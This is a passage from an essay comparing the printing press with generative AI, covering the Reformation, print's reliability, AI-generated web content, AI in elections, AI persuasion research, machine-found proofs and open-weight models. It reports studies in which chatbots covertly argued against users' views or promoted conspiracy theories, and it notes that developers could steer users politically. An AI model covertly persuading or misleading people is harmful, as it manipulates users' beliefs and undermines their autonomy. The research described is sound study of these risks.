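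Law then helped turn religious disagreement into conflict between states. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, but it left out Calvinists, whose numbers were growing. The Thirty Years War began in 1618, a century after Luther's theses, when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Habsburg king. Pamphlets had spread the beliefs on both sides, but that can't explain why the war began when it did or why foreign kings joined it.

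The war also reversed some of the gains from print. German presses' output fell by roughly 80%, and parts of north-eastern Germany lost up to 30% of their people. By 1800, German cities with early presses had grown less than those without. Across Europe, the raw growth advantage of cities with early presses had shrunk from 20 percentage points to 7, although it holds up better when Dittmar allows for cities' other characteristics. He does not treat these wars as bad luck, because print had helped spread the Reformation that led to them. An estimate of the press's benefits should therefore count at least part of this damage against them.

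### Could scholars trust a printed page?

Science is harder to measure than city growth, and historians disagree about what print contributed to it. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that scribes introduced new mistakes with every copy, so scholars spent much of their effort preserving what they already had. Printing gave them many lasting copies of the same text, which they could compare. One of her examples is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. As a teenager he could check two sets of printed tables, one based on Ptolemy and one on Copernicus, against the planets and see that both were wrong.

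Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early print was much less reliable than this. Printers pirated one another's books and corrected pages partway through a run, so copies of the same edition could differ. Readers had to judge a book by the people who had made it, and print became trustworthy only because printers, booksellers and scholars worked for a long time to make it so. Johns describes how Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the star catalogue of John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, in 1712 against his will. Flamsteed later got hold of most of the copies and burned them.

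Johns is convincing about the printers, but print only had to be more uniform than handwriting. Astronomers could copy notes from one another's copies of Copernicus because the pages matched closely enough. Johns's objection also matters less for the Reformation, where, as Rubin points out, print's advantage over scribes was speed. When optimists discuss science, they usually mention Eisenstein's explanation of how readers could find errors but leave out Johns's explanation of why anyone believed the corrections.

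Some numerical evidence supports Eisenstein. Dittmar and Seabold report that after printing arrived, professors' salaries at Italian universities rose sharply, especially in subjects such as astronomy and medicine, and universities devoted a larger share of their courses to the sciences. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and much else was changing in Renaissance Italy at the time.

### Did print "democratize" knowledge?

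The art historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) thinks the title phrase of her *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, a favourite of optimists, makes no sense, and she criticises it word by word. People had been pressing words and images onto surfaces since ancient Mesopotamia. Gutenberg's machine was useless without paper, roads and customers who could already read. Democratization means giving more people political representation, whereas the press made a product cheaper, and some cheap products are bad for democracy. She adds that people learn a great deal without books and that much of what printers sold was rubbish.

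Hoffman and others arguably use "democratize" loosely, to mean that many more people could get hold of ideas once reserved for a few. Access did widen in that sense. Dittmar and Seabold find that book prices, adjusted for changes in content and format, fell by 1.7% a year for over a century, a total drop of more than four fifths. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find in *Language, Knowledge, and Growth* that books in spoken languages rose from around 30% of titles in 1500 to almost 60% in 1600.

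However, that second finding partly supports Drimmer. Binzel and colleagues date the change to the years just after 1517. For two generations before then, printers had mostly produced Latin books for people who knew Latin. Although the press had hardly changed, printers changed what they produced because a religious movement wanted ordinary people to read.

### How long did people wait?

Palmer's bankrupt printers show that printing took decades to become a viable business, and readers often waited longer for printed books. Thomas Platter, a Swiss printer born in 1499, remembered a school where nine teachers lectured in one room at the same time and nobody had a printed book. Estimates of total output in the first fifty years range from the 8 million books that Christian History Institute's *Preachers and printers* quotes from Eisenstein to the 20 million volumes in *What is an Incunabulum?*.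 The second source gives almost 200 million for the following century, so most of the growth came later.

The economic gains are even harder to date. Dittmar's population figures come only once a century, so printing cities could have pulled ahead in 1510 or in 1590. Nobody has found a gain for Europe as a whole in the data for that period.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in New Savanna, accepts that the wars of religion should be counted but says that anyone redoing history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat". He is judging from five centuries later, however. A German born in 1600 might have paid less for books than her great-grandparents had, but she had a fair chance of losing her home or family to the Thirty Years' War. Large gains for later generations don't compensate the people who live through the change, and the people who have to decide what to do about AI now are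 living through one.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI* quotes Hoffman as saying that the AI transformation will come "at a faster speed than anything else in history". Some of the delay with print had practical causes that AI avoids. A printer's equipment cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages, and he needed trade routes to reach buyers, whereas AI companies can use the existing internet. AI can also do some of the intellectual work itself. It has proved long-open mathematical theorems without first needing a new generation of mathematicians to learn from books.

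Other delays had little to do with the supply of presses. Universities had to change what they taught, scholars had to work out which books to believe, and rulers took until 1648 to settle how Catholic and Protestant states would live together in the Holy Roman Empire. More pamphlets in 1520 would not have sped up that settlement and might have started the fighting sooner. If AI's benefits depend on similar changes in schools, courts and governments, faster adoption will hasten the disruption but not all of the benefits.

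Hoffman responds that waiting also leads to deaths. He thinks a medical assistant on every phone is within reach, and that delaying it would prolong the suffering of people who have no doctor. He may well be right about a use like that, since patients could benefit before many institutions had changed. His argument is weaker for changes that could cause serious conflict, because people need time to agree on new rules. Europeans had about sixty years between Gutenberg's Bible and Luther's theses, and took another 130 to reach the settlement of 1648.

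## What generative AI has done so far and where it differs from print

Generative AI has been in wide use for four years, which is too short a time to look for gains like those Dittmar measured in printing cities. It is long enough for a first check of the pessimists' forecast, based on print, that technology that makes text cheap to produce will overwhelm people with falsehoods. AI has certainly produced a great deal of text, but there is much less evidence that it has misled people on a large scale, although chatbots can change minds in a way that no book can.

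### Why some researchers expected no flood

The best-known case against the forecast is *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), in which Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier called the fear overblown. They argued that false stories were already free, plentiful and easy to write, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users read most of them, often because they were strong partisans or distrusted institutions, and this group could already find as many as they wanted. Most additional false stories would therefore go unread.

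They gave similar replies to the fears that AI would make misinformation more convincing and better targeted. People could already fake photographs with Photoshop, yet fact-checkers had more trouble with crude edits and pictures taken out of context than with sophisticated fakes. AI could also help honest journalists, and reliable news is far more common than falsehood. AI would therefore have to increase the appeal of falsehood 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news for falsehood to benefit more overall. Anyone who wants to mislead particular voters still has to pay to reach them, and generative AI doesn't make that cheaper. Gutenberg also found it harder to reach buyers than to make books.

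Simon and his co-authors admitted that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive news media. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that chatbots would befriend people and then mislead them, because it was "entirely speculative at the moment". Researchers studying persuasion have since tested something close to this.

### A quarter of the web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the public web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that by August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures include old pages, so AI's share of new writing is presumably higher.

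Software that detects AI text sometimes flags human writing or misses AI writing. The researchers estimated the false alarms by running their detectors on pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone wrote with AI. They estimated the misses from texts whose origin they knew, then corrected the totals for both kinds of error.

AI text is most common on websites that few other sites link to. It appeared on 11.6% of pages on the few hundred most central domains, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, compared with 27.5% on the least central ones, which belong mainly to small businesses, local groups and private individuals. Visokay and colleagues summarise an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025 that found AI text in about 9% of articles, mostly in small local papers.

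These figures don't measure falsehood. A pizza restaurant that uses AI to write its home page adds to the 24% without misleading anyone. The pattern fits the view that the supply of content matters less than its reach, although links are only a rough measure of readership.

Simon and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that misinformation has an effect only when people see it, but their argument has a gap. AI companies train their models on text from the web, so a page with no human readers can still influence what a chatbot tells millions of people. An unread pamphlet in 1520 could not influence the public in this way.

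### AI in elections since 2024

In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay applied the same argument to voting and again judged the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". In the United States, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found only about $50,000 worth of AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. Its September 2026 update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, listed at least 164 ads worth just under $80 million. According to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the project had found 220 ads worth more than $137 million by October, including one that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

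The project finds these ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own staff's viewing, so it misses ads where the AI is hard to spot and undercounts the use of AI. It also includes ads that AI merely enhanced, so its total is too high to use as a count of deceptive ads.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli looked for evidence that AI persuasion was having an effect and found none. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI ads, yet polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. That is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. His figures for chatbots that text voters are stronger evidence. Only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10–20% of those continued the conversation for an hour or more, which comes to two or three voters per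 thousand. He also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

A more recent operation did better. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who says that legitimate outlets published some of the operation's work. To reach people, the operatives relied on the outlets' readers and reputations, much as Kramer had relied on the pope's. Publication does not show how many readers believed the stories.

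It is also early to judge AI's role in the 2026 elections. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses may not come to light until 2027 or later, just as the Trump campaign's 2016 digital advertising came to light only after that election.

Voters say they don't trust AI much, but many use it to learn about elections. Xinhua cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information. One in five planned to use it to research a race, and about two in five had already received election details in an AI search summary.

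### A text that can argue back

A pamphlet can't answer an objection, but a chatbot can write an argument and also defend it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI persuades people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Talking to an AI moved their ratings by about 13 points compared with a non-political chat. That was 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters achieved, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers achieved. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21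 pence, and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won by producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were poor at noticing the false ones. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes an earlier experiment in which arguments became less accurate as they included more information. So AI's advantage comes from producing a lot of text at low cost, which people usually associate with print, but AI aims that text at one reader at a time.

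People may also resist arguments less when they know they come from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant debated a language model, but some thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it, and they shifted their own views more.

The hardest evidence for optimists to dismiss comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and it was not consistently more persuasive when arguing against the theory. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and telling the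 AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

Simon has since partly changed his mind. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he accepts that AI can persuade people but argues that getting their attention is harder. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the message.

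A field experiment supports him. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone to keep debating it.

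That conclusion is reasonable for chatbots people use for other things. But an economic policy may seldom come up in ordinary use, so the effect could be small because users rarely saw the arguments, not because they resisted them. A chatbot that people deliberately consult about politics would be closer to the open conversation. Even then, much of the effect may fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

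### Where an answer comes from

In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (2023), a Wall Street Journal essay, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argue that print multiplied human thought whereas AI distils it. Printed books let scholars repeat one another's work, so knowledge grew in steps that others could test and teach. A language model condenses billions of pages into an answer without showing how it got there, which leaves people with knowledge they don't understand. When the three asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's views about technology, it invented five and misdated the sixth.

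Qadri and colleagues explain how language models lose track of sources. An index, a library catalogue or a list of search results points to a document that has an author and an address. A language model learns how likely fragments of words are to follow one another, and it blends patterns from all its training text before it writes. A claim from a scientific paper and a claim from a chat forum can therefore come out in the same style. Disagreement disappears too, because the reader can't see which views were common in the training text and which were rare. An encyclopedia entry also condenses a subject, but it is signed, so critics can challenge the person who wrote it.

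Chatbots that search the web and cite pages partly restore readers' ability to trace a claim to its source. Qadri and colleagues accept this but think the improvement is shallow, because the reader still sees a rewritten version first and the model no longer holds the distinct sources that a citation would point to. Their objection is strongest for claims that come from the model's training. When a claim comes from a page the chatbot has just retrieved, the reader can open the link and compare, which is all that a footnote in a book allows.

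Early print had unreliable provenance too, but every pamphlet had an author and a printer whom people could in principle trace. A sentence that a model generates from millions of documents may have no single origin. For that reason, Qadri and colleagues suggest that in some uses a model should only search and summarise a fixed collection that others can audit.

### Whether AI can add to knowledge

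In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued that language models, like the printing press, pass on what people already know. They classed the models with writing, print and libraries as "cultural technologies", which help people use what others have learned. In their account, innovation requires testing ideas against the world.

Researchers gave children, adults and language models problems such as how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid (which people associate with coffee), a plant pot (which would work) and a succulent. Across such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. Language models did much worse and tended to choose things like the lid. In another experiment, four-year-olds worked out which blocks made a machine light up by trying different ones. Language models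 struggled to identify the right blocks when given the children's observations in words.

Those models date from 2023. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was new, so language models can no longer be regarded as only transmitting what people already know.

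Someone who shares Gopnik's view could fairly point out that mathematics needs no contact with the physical world, and that Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But a proof checker provides much of what Yiu and colleagues said was missing, since it rejects a wrong step however plausible it looks. Their distinction between imitating and testing has held up better than their classification of language models as purely imitative.

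Gopnik kept the classification in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in Science with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. The label can still apply despite the proof, because a technology can add to knowledge as well as pass it on. The comparison with print covers only passing it on.

The proof is also an example of the gap that Kissinger and his co-authors feared. It ran to 17 million lines, and mathematicians could be sure the hypothesis was true before anyone had read the whole argument. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version is still very long, but people have a better chance of understanding it.

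### Many printers, few AI companies

Pope Leo X couldn't control print partly because there were too many printers to watch. Setting up as a printer cost several years of a craftsman's wages. Kissinger and his co-authors put the cost of training the largest AI models at more than $1 billion each, and expected control of them to be "highly concentrated" even as their use spread. A government that wanted to restrict what leading models write would have to deal with only a few companies.

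Those companies can influence public argument even if every campaign has equal access to their products. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can decide which positions its model will argue for. A developer can use this control well, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies when Costello and colleagues asked it to. But a company could also use it to push all its users in one direction, and even a shift of one point could decide a close election. Luther's opponents, by contrast, could hire a printer and reply.

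Open-weight models are the main counterweight. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter it. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading American systems. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). As with Luther's pamphlets, nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it. Open weights make censorship harder, but they also let users remove safeguards like the ones that stopped GPT-5.2.

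Copying a model is much easier than making one. A printer who could reprint Luther could use the same type to print an answer to him. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can adjust it, but few could afford to train a rival from scratch, so most start with whatever the model's maker built in.
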